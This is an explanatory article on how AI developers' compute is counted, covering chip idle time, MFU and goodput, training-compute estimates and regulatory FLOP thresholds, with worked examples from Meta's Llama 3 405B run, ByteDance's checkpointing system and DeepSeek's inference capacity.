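# Counting the compute an AI developer uses: interrupted training, idle inference chips and regulatory thresholds

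## What is counted: chips, hours, operations and electricity

Companies that develop large AI models train and run them on tens of thousands of specialised processors, called chips, accelerators or GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original purpose). Compute is the work these processors do. Compute accounting means recording how much of this work a developer's chips did, which chips did it, for what purpose and under what counting rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the firms that rent out chips, uses the term for estimates of how much compute one customer uses on one cluster, a group of chips wired together for shared tasks.

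Developers keep such records to manage an expensive resource. Governments now need them too, because some laws and proposed treaties impose duties based on the amount of computing used to build an AI model, or on the size of the cluster that could produce one. The number of chips a developer owns is a poor measure of how much useful work they do, because chips sit idle while awaiting repairs, data or customers, and a failure can erase part of what they have computed.

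### Why chips stand idle

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token (the forward pass), then the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters. The largest runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*.

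Inference means using a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. It needs only forward passes. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, combines inference with parameter updates. The model generates answers or actions, called rollouts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the grades guide the next update.

The chips in a training run work in step, so one broken part can halt thousands of them. Developers therefore save copies of the run's state, called checkpoints, at intervals and restart from the latest one after a failure. The chips then have to repeat any work they did after that checkpoint.

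Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, written for the data-centre standards body Uptime Institute, lists several causes of waiting besides failures. Months-long runs are complicated to prepare, which leaves gaps between projects. Chips wait for the network when they exchange results, and for storage when training data arrive slowly. They also stop computing while a checkpoint is saved, as the data move from chip memory to server memory and then to storage. According to Smolaks, training servers are operational 80% of the time on average.

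Inference poses a different difficulty because users decide when the work arrives. SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization*, a glossary entry from a firm that researches the chip industry, lists causes of low utilization such as gaps between requests, too few simultaneous users, and pauses while an AI agent waits for an outside tool. An operator that wants quick answers at the busiest hour has to hold enough chips for that hour, and some of them are idle for the rest of the day.

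### One invented fleet

A fleet is all the chips a developer owns, rents or has at its disposal. The table shows the state of a hypothetical developer's fleet, averaged over a month. The fleet has 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips often used as a yardstick. Every number in the table is made up for illustration.

| Stage | Training | Inference | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fleet | | | 100,000 |
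| Installed | | | 90,000 |
| Assigned to a job | 50,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Busy | 45,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Doing work that is kept | 43,200 | 15,000 | 58,200 |

The first 10,000 chips to drop out are still in crates or in halls that don't have power or a network yet. Another 10,000 are installed but unassigned, either because the developer is keeping them as spares or because they are between projects. At any moment, a tenth of the chips assigned to training are waiting for a checkpoint to finish, a repair or a restart. Half of the inference chips are waiting for user requests. Failures also destroy 4% of what the busy training chips compute, equivalent to the output of 1,800 of them.

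Compute is billed by the chip-hour, meaning one chip held for one hour whether or not it does anything useful. The training job alone uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day. About 1.04 million of those go into work that the developer keeps, and even then the chips do not run at full speed.

### Busy share, MFU and goodput

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of the kind AI models consist of. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures speed, so they are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 TFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. This is an upper limit, because peak speed is a chip's theoretical speed if it never had to wait.

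Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed used for operations that the model's mathematics requires. The usual formula, given in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), multiplies the tokens processed per second by the operations required for each token, then divides by the peak speed. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains at 8,000 tokens a second on each H100. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (explained below), so each token needs 48 billion operations and each chip does 384 TFLOP/s of required work. With a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the MFU is 39%.

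This would be a respectable result. Smolaks gives 35% to 45% for well-optimised models and says anything above 50% counted as state of the art in early 2025. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20% to 60%. Some of the shortfall is physical, because data move through memory more slowly than the arithmetic units can use them, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

In monitoring tools, "GPU utilization" usually means something else, the busy share, which is the proportion of time a tool reports a chip as running something. Smolaks describes this reading as the share of the chip's processing units that are executing at a given time. But SemiAnalysis says that basic tools show only whether a kernel, a small program running on the chip, was present, so a kernel on a single unit makes the whole chip read as busy. Both agree that a chip can show 100% while doing little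 or no arithmetic, for example because it is moving data in and out of memory.

If a slow network cuts the 8-billion-parameter model's pace to 4,000 tokens a second, its MFU falls to 19%. The busy share is still 100% if the program that exchanges data between chips stays loaded while it waits.

Comparing MFU between different chips can mislead, because a chip with a lower MFU may still perform more operations per second. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% for pretraining, the long first stage of training, on a version of Nvidia's newer B300 with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. That works out to about 470 TFLOP/s per chip, slightly more than the 445 TFLOP/s an H100 delivers at 45%, the top of Smolaks' range.

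The 21% is the run's steady-state figure. Warm-up after restarts lowered the average over executed steps to 18%, reducing speed by about a seventh. *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that delivered throughput also depends on the supply of training batches and, in reinforcement learning, on rollouts arriving in time.

Goodput is a name for what remains after such losses: the share of capacity that ends up as progress the developer keeps. It needs a stated denominator. In the invented fleet 43,200 of the 50,000 chips assigned to training do work that is kept, which is a goodput of 86% in chip time. If they run at an MFU of 40%, the goodput against peak speed is about 35%. Measured against the whole fleet of 100,000 it is 17%. All three figures are correct, and a developer could publish any of them. (Google breaks goodput down into waiting, lost work and slow programs.)

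### Two ways to estimate a training run

Training compute is the total number of operations that a counting rule attributes to making a model. Outsiders and regulators estimate it in two ways, both described in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

One way starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

According to Erben and colleagues, the factor of six is the sum of the operations in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, in effect one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. In the Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens requires 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula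 should include only those active parameters.

The six is an approximation that leaves out the operations used for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in a text. Those operations grow with the length of the text, but omitting them often makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

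The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The Commission applies this to a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Converting the hours to seconds and multiplying by 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The weak point is the assumed utilisation, because Erben and colleagues consider an MFU anywhere from 20% to 60% normal. Across that range, the same chip-hours give between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a threefold difference.

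Where developers have disclosed enough to use both methods, the estimates are close. Erben and colleagues show 23 such models from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and training, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is accurate enough to identify the order of magnitude of a model's compute, but less adequate for a model just below a legal limit. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design, but they recommend that developers report both estimates.

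Peak speed also depends on number precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need simpler circuits to multiply, so a chip can process more of them per second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 989.4 TFLOP/s as the H100's peak at 16 bits. Going down to 8 bits typically doubles the speed, according to Erben and colleagues, which gives the H100 a peak of about 1,979 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI uses this 8-bit figure for its H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses other chips as a number of H100s.

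A run in which each H100 does 400 TFLOP/s of required work therefore has an MFU of 40% against the 16-bit peak and 20% against the 8-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right total when used with its own peak, but someone who takes the 40% from one document and the 8-bit peak from another will get twice the true figure.

### Useful, recomputed, lost and idle time

Developers also repeat some operations deliberately to save memory, a practice called recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and instead of storing them all, developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would add two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of a third. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a hypothetical case with a larger difference, in which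 an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

Both numbers in that example can be correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates the operations a model's mathematics requires (model FLOP) from those the chips carry out (hardware FLOP). MFU counts only model FLOP, so recomputation lowers it. Methods that read counters on the chip are more sensitive to repeated work. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes one that combines a chip's clock speed with a counter of activity in its matrix-multiplication units. An operator can run it across a whole fleet without knowing anything about the models.

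An installed chip's time falls into four kinds. The last column divides the invented fleet's 90,000 installed chips among these kinds, also assuming that recomputation takes a tenth of the training time that survives.

| Chip time | What happens | Busy share | Effect on MFU | Invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Required operations whose result the developer or a user keeps | Busy | Raises it | 53,880 |
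| Recomputed | Deliberate repeats that save memory | Busy | Lowers it | 4,320 |
| Lost | Work after the last checkpoint, gone when the run fails | Busy | Raises it, unless the developer subtracts the work afterwards | 1,800 |
| Idle | Waiting for a job, data, repairs or users | Usually not busy | Lowers it if the waiting falls within the measured period | 30,000 |

Lost time is the hardest of these to see from outside because, until the failure, the chip's activity and electricity use are the same as in useful time. The formula based on parameters and tokens excludes lost work as long as the token count includes only tokens that went into the final model. The hardware formula includes it if the hours cover the whole run and the utilisation figure comes from the steady state.

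### What an electricity meter can add

Electricity use may offer a simple check on these counts, because all computing draws power. The relevant quantities are IT power, which is the power the computing equipment draws, and PUE (power usage effectiveness), which is the whole facility's energy use divided by that of the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses account for most of the difference between the two energy figures.

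Idle chips still draw power. Smolaks cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that an idle GPU server uses around 20% of its nameplate power, the maximum its manufacturer states. Suppose each installed chip in the invented fleet, together with its share of the server, has a nameplate power of 1 kilowatt, and busy chips draw 80% of that. The 60,000 busy chips then draw 48 megawatts and the 30,000 idle ones draw 6 megawatts. With a PUE of 1.2, the whole site draws about 65 megawatts.

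Working backwards from the 65 megawatts is much harder. A chip that is moving data draws far less power than one that is multiplying matrices, though both may be reported as fully busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* similarly notes that whether MFU predicts power depends on whether arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck. Many published estimates multiply chip-hours by rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) tested this method on H100 servers and found errors of 27% to 37%. A model fitted to measurements reduced the average error to 11.5%, but it requires the number of operations as an input, which an outsider with only a meter reading does not have.

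### Why laws count operations

Legislators who want to regulate the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for this first selection. Scaling laws, which researchers have observed across many models, link more training compute to lower loss, the model's prediction error. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

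Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins. A cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms.

Each step in the argument holds only roughly, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations every year, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover different kinds of models from those its drafters had in mind. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, and base most other decisions on tests of what a model can do.

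Training has also changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute, and at most 14%, except in one small robotics model. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages of training, and they recommended counting any computation that directly updates the model. They also wrote that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. I think thresholds are still justified as a first filter, but the choice of what to count now matters much more.

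A quantity trigger takes effect when the operations used to develop one model pass a set number, such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP. A capacity trigger takes effect when a cluster's peak speed or number of chips passes a limit, whether or not anyone uses the cluster. Heim and Koessler point out that US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, contained both, requiring reports on models above 10^26 operations and on clusters above a certain capacity in operations per second.

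The invented fleet would meet the two triggers at different times. Its 50,000 training chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a capacity trigger could apply on the day they are connected, even if every chip is idle. If all the chips train one model at an MFU of 40%, with the waiting and losses in the first table, they add about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of surviving work a day. The model's training compute then passes 10^25 FLOP after about a week and 10^26 FLOP after 68 days.

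### The missing standard

Companies record money under shared accounting rules, so outsiders can compare their books. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University called for similar standards for compute. It wrote that large companies and cloud providers had their own tracking tools, but that there was no generally accepted standard and practices could differ even between divisions of one company. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to work with industry on a common standard.

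Partial rules exist. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, and leaving out recomputation and discarded versions of a model. The European Commission's guidelines have official standing, but they let developers choose any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. Both documents deal with the training compute of a single model and don't set out how to account for a whole fleet of chips, including idle hours, lost work and the chips that serve users.

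Even training compute had no agreed counting method as of 10 October 2025, when Erben and colleagues published a study that lists this gap among the open problems. Two developers with identical fleets can report different figures for utilisation, goodput and the compute behind a model, even if both count correctly by their own rules.

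## Llama 3 405B: what a training run loses to failures and checkpoints

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, after training it on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, sorts every unexpected stop in 54 days of pretraining by cause, and gives the speed of the chips and the number of operations the model required. Public records of large runs are rarely this detailed. The record is now dated, and Meta has since reported smaller losses on twice as many chips, but an outsider can still use it to get from a developer's chip-hours to a figure for training compute.

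### What stopped the run

The job stopped 466 times in the 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

| Cause of unexpected stop | Stops | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
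| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other GPU problems, including silent data corruption | 48 | 11% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The shares here are calculated from the counts. Meta printed 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%, and the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The correction also raises the share for all GPU problems from 58.7% to 64%. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, caused six of the stops.

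Individual chips were reliable. Over 54 days, 16,384 chips amount to 21.2 million chip-hours, and there was one unexpected stop for every 51,000 of them. That is almost six years of continuous operation for a single chip. The stops were frequent because so many chips had to work in sync.

Most of the stops were also short. Meta's software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta puts effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, at more than 90%. The run therefore lost less than 10% of the 54 days, or about 130 hours. Even if the stops caused all of that loss, the average stop lost at most 17 minutes.

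Meta blamed confirmed or suspected hardware problems for about 78% of the unexpected stops, which works out to one every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead cites Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, a number that comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 stops, including the planned ones.

Some problems slowed the run without stopping it. A single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others, and throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. These slowdowns lower MFU but don't reduce effective training time.

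### From chip-hours to training compute

Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. That would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, so the 54-day record covers at most about 69% of the chip time. Running at the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s for all those hours, the chips would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reports that training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35% of that.

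While the run was going, MFU was above 35%. Meta reports an MFU of 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, where each group of chips had a smaller batch of data. MFU was 38% in a later stage that trained the model on texts of up to 131,072 tokens.

Interruptions probably explain most of the difference. The figures in the table are calculated from the chip-hours, assuming that the whole run had the main configuration's 41% MFU and that effective training time was exactly 90%.

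| Quantity | FLOP | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30.84 million chip-hours at 16-bit peak | 1.10 × 10^26 | 100% |
| The same hours at 41% MFU | 4.5 × 10^25 | 41% |
| The same, with 90% effective training time | 4.05 × 10^25 | 37% |
| Meta's published training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |

The remaining two percentage points may come from the way Meta counted operations. The published number matches the short formula, which leaves out attention. Erben and colleagues' detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which nearly matches the figure in the third row of the table. In its benchmarking instructions for the model, NVIDIA uses 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per 8,192-token sequence. Over the whole training set, this comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 9% more than the short formula gives.

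The close match is partly luck, because several inputs are uncertain. "Higher than 90%" could mean 91% or 96%. The model card defines training time as the total GPU time required for training each model, which might include the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. The 15.6 trillion training tokens may or may not include the roughly 800 billion tokens of the long-text stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* links the 15.6 trillion to the shorter texts of the main stage and then describes the long-text stage as a continuation. If those 800 billion tokens are additional, the published figure omits another 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5%, not counting the compute for attention.

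An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have overestimated the total compute. The 50% utilisation in the European Commission's worked example would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 44% above Meta's figure. Even the correct steady-state MFU of 41% gives a result 18% too high, because it doesn't account for the time when training was stopped.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Each GPU in the Llama run saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. Meta built a storage system of 7,500 servers that could write 2 terabytes a second continuously and 7 at its peak. If every GPU had saved the full 4 gigabytes, a checkpoint would have totaled 66 terabytes and taken 33 seconds to write at the continuous rate.

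After a failure, the software stops the job, finds and replaces the faulty server, reconnects the GPUs and loads the latest checkpoint. (Power draw can change by tens of megawatts when all the chips stop or start together.)

Frequent checkpoints reduce the amount of repeated work, but each one may pause training. Suppose the pause lasts w, the interval between checkpoints is T and the mean time between failures is M. Pauses take up a share w/T of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, and this happens once every M. Together:

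share of time lost ≈ w/T + T/(2M)

The first term shrinks as the interval gets longer and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(2M) = w/T², and therefore:

best interval ≈ √(2 × w × M)

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2w/M). *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for Meta's research clusters and credits it to Young and Daly, whose work on checkpoints long predates language models.

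For the Llama run, M is 3.1 hours. If we assume that each save pauses training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 14 minutes, and saving and lost work together take about 7.3% of the time. Saving half as often would raise that to 9.2%, so the exact interval matters little.

If each restart takes five minutes, restarts add 2.7 percentage points to the loss, bringing the total to 10%, the limit of what Meta reported. Planned stops also took time, so Meta's pauses or restarts were probably shorter than assumed here.

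The formula assumes that failures arrive at random and at a steady rate, that the pause is much shorter than the interval, and that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures. Real failures are often clustered, but the average loss can still be close to the prediction. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a pretraining run on 504 GPUs in which 23 sessions ended abnormally, losing an average of 0.98 hours of work each. Checkpoints in one stage of that run were 2.2 hours apart, so the formula would predict an average loss of 1.1 hours.

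### ByteDance's attempt to save after every step

Shortening the pause for each checkpoint would greatly reduce the time lost. If the pause fell from 30 seconds to one second, the best interval between checkpoints for the Llama run would be 2.5 minutes, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost work would together take up 1.3% of the time.

ByteDance's system for managing training jobs, ByteRobust, goes further and can save a checkpoint after every training step. Each machine copies its part of the model's state into its own main memory and sends a second copy to another machine when the network has spare capacity. Wan and colleagues tested this on models with 70 and 256 billion parameters and on up to 16,384 GPUs. Training paused for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per checkpoint, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for the ordinary method in Megatron-LM, a common software package for training large models.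 Training speed fell by less than 0.9%.

When a failure loses so little work, finding the fault takes longer than redoing the work. According to Wan and colleagues, a crash with an error message takes about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. A job that hangs gives no error message, and engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause. In a case of silent data corruption, they ran tests for more than eight hours before they identified the faulty machines.

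ByteRobust therefore gives up some precision for speed. It checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network parts every 30 seconds. When a job hangs, it compares what the software is doing on each machine, looks for machines that differ from the majority, and removes the whole group they belong to. A group might have eight machines, of which one or two are usually faulty. ByteDance keeps enough spare machines, with their software already loaded, to cover 99% of the expected cases. A job on 1,024 machines has four spares.

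Many failures do not require new hardware. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, retrying on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures. *Leto* (2026), a paper on this kind of recovery, cites a study on 256 GPUs in which restarting the software was enough in 73% of cases.

Wan and colleagues report results for two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation. One trained a conventional model with more than 70 billion parameters for three months, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model for one month. In both, up to 97% of elapsed time was productive. ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in the longer job, about one every 12 hours, and 125 in the shorter one, about one every six. At Llama's failure rate per chip, a job on 9,600 chips would stop unexpectedly every 5.3 hours. This comparison is rough because ByteDance's incidents include manual restarts and the two companies may classify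 problems differently. The mixture-of-experts job restarted more often, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its need for more custom code.

ByteDance measured the 97% itself and counted only the machines in the job, so waiting spares and healthy machines removed along with faulty ones don't lower the figure.

Some interruptions save more time than they take. Manual restarts to change code or data made up 17% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded across its platform in three months. In the two production jobs, engineers used restarts to install faster versions of the training code, which raised MFU by 25% in one job and 58% in the other compared with the initial version. Without these restarts, the jobs would have had higher goodput but finished later.

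### Failures at 100,000 chips

If every chip carries the same independent risk of failure, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues checked this rule against 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. On the larger cluster, it closely matched the results for jobs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. It projected a failure every 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes at 131,072. The Llama run, on newer chips in a different cluster, went longer between failures than the rule projected for 16,384 GPUs.

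The risk per chip varies widely, however. On one of the research clusters, the failure rate rose from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. Driver bugs, faulty network links and new health checks all contributed. Newer hardware can also be less reliable. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

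The next table applies the Llama run's failure rate to jobs of other sizes, again with an assumed 30-second pause and five-minute restarts.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval | Saving and lost work | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 12.4 hours | 27 minutes | 4% | 0.7% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 7% | 2.7% |
| 32,768 | 93 minutes | 10 minutes | 10% | 5% |
| 98,304 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 18% | 16% |

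The losses from saving checkpoints and from lost work grow with the square root of the number of chips, because the developer can save more often. Restart losses grow in direct proportion to the number of chips, or faster if larger jobs also take longer to restart.

Meta's later results show that a developer can beat these projections. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with an effective training time of 95% to 97%. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 unexpected ones in the Llama run. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the job stopped about nine times a day, losing five to eight minutes each time. Faulty GPU computation had dropped from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth most common, after Meta fixed specific faults and isolated bad GPUs more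 aggressively.

Salpekar and colleagues considered the usual method unworkable at around 100,000 GPUs. They expected a failure every 18 minutes. A restart took up to ten minutes, partly because the communication software needed about 200 seconds to connect 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. A ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes of training before the next failure, an effective training time of 44%.

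The 44% figure depends heavily on the 18 minutes between failures. At the failure rate of Meta's own 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail only every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. The failure rate of the older A100 research cluster would give an interval close to 18 minutes. However, the 44% does not subtract the work lost in each failure. *PHOENIX* (2026), citing the same Meta research, gives a usual interval of about 33 minutes between permanent checkpoints (100 steps of about 20 seconds each). A job that fails every 18 minutes would usually fail before reaching the next checkpoint.

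Salpekar and colleagues divide the job into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and process different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. The others continue with less data per step, and the repaired replica fetches the current state from them before it rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this method reduced the stall per failure from ten minutes to three, and they calculate that effective training time would rise to 80%. They also found no significant loss of model quality, but they extrapolated this from experiments with 256 GPUs.

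Newer systems link more GPUs so tightly that they work almost as one device, which can increase the damage from each failure because one broken GPU affects the whole group. In a cluster of 32,000 GPUs that splits its work across groups of 64, losing 0.1% of the GPUs is enough to reduce availability to 94%, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025).

### Comparing reported goodput

Goodput varies more among recent runs than their size would suggest. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a goodput of 77.0% of elapsed time for a 21.9-day pretraining run. Goodput was 73.2% for most of the run, then rose to 92.3% in the last fifth of the steps, after the developers relaunched the job with infrastructure fixes.

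Combining goodput with MFU gives a number comparable to Llama's 35%. If the retained steps ran at the run's average MFU of 18%, about 14% of the chips' peak 16-bit compute went into training that was kept. Repairing the infrastructure helped with only part of the shortfall. The slow warm-up after each restart, for instance, lowers MFU but doesn't change goodput.

Uptime is a weaker measure because a cluster can be up while its chips repeat lost work. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports a weekly uptime of more than 99%, an average of four days between hardware failures, and a longest uninterrupted session of 288 hours. That uptime figure can't be compared with ByteDance's 97% or the 77% in *Beam Model Technical Report*.

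### What the published FLOP figure leaves out

Multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.79 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which rounds to Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's figure therefore excludes idle time, lost work and recomputation.

Leaving recomputation out of the count probably makes little difference for this run, because Meta trained on texts of 8,000 tokens without it. Recomputation is also called activation checkpointing, which is unrelated to the checkpoints that save copies of a run.

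Lost work can only be estimated. If checkpoints were 14 minutes apart, each failure would destroy seven minutes of work on average, and the 419 unexpected stops would have erased about 48 hours of computing on 16,384 chips. At 400 TFLOP/s per chip, the speed Meta reports for the main configuration, that is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the published total. Including it would hardly have changed the figure for Llama, whether or not the law counts it.

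The 30.84 million chip-hours probably include lost work and waiting during restarts, since the GPUs remained assigned to the job. They exclude chips that were never assigned to the job. Meta's cluster had 24,000 GPUs, and the pretraining job used at most 16,384 of them.

Protection against failures could greatly widen the gap between performed and published operations. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that groups of GPUs process some of each other's data as well as their own, so that the results survive when a server fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with traditional replication, but with a computation overhead of two to three times. If that overhead means two to three times the operations, training a model like Llama 3.1 405B this way would take between 7.6 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while the short formula would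 still give 3.8 × 10^25.

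## DeepSeek and Alibaba: how much inference capacity stands idle

To answer users quickly at busy times, a company has to keep more inference chips ready than it needs on average. Companies rarely disclose how many more, but two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published figures. DeepSeek's figures cover one day of its service in early 2025, and Alibaba's cover a cloud platform where it runs hundreds of models for customers.

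### DeepSeek's nodes over 24 hours

*Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a page from Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, reproduces DeepSeek's account of the 24 hours from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025, Chinese time. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, to answer all requests to its V3 and R1 models, including those from its free website and app. Each server, called a node, held eight chips.

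DeepSeek had 278 nodes (2,224 chips) in service at the busiest time and an average of 226.75 nodes (1,814 chips), 18% below the peak. If it had held all 278 nodes for the whole day, it would have needed another 9,840 chip-hours beyond the 43,536 it used. At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes, those extra hours would cost about $20,000 a day.

DeepSeek instead moved nodes from the service to research and training at night, when demand was low. It also offered automatic off-peak discounts, which encourage customers to postpone less urgent work. Such discounts show when a company has spare capacity, but not how much.

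The 18% is therefore the share of peak capacity that DeepSeek could use for something else, averaged over the day. It isn't the share of chips that stood idle, because the released nodes may have run other jobs all night, and some of the nodes still in service may have had no requests to process.

### How much arithmetic the nodes did

DeepSeek's token counts allow a rough estimate of how heavily the nodes in service were used. Users sent 608 billion input tokens that day. For 342 billion of them, or 56%, DeepSeek had stored the intermediate results from earlier requests that began with the same text, so the chips processed only the other 266 billion. They also generated 168 billion output tokens, bringing the total processed to 434 billion.

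According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2025), V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Inference needs only the forward pass, at two operations per active parameter per token:

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 434 × 10^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

If the H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, 989 TFLOP/s, then 1,814 of them could perform at most 1.55 × 10^23 FLOP in a day. The nodes in service therefore reached about 21% of their 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek ran the matrix multiplications at 8 bits, and the nodes reached only 10% of their 8-bit peak. A mistake in counting cached tokens would matter almost as much, because treating all 608 billion input tokens as processed would raise the 21% to 37%.

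The average combines two very different figures, one for prefill, in which the model reads a prompt, and one for decoding, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. DeepSeek ran the two on separate nodes and reported average speeds per node of 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, and 14,800 output tokens a second. Dividing the day's tokens by these speeds gives the number of nodes each kind of work occupied.

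| Work | Nodes | Tokens processed | FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 95.5 | 266 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 30% |
| Decoding | 131.4 | 168 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 14% |
| Both | 226.9 | 434 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 21% |

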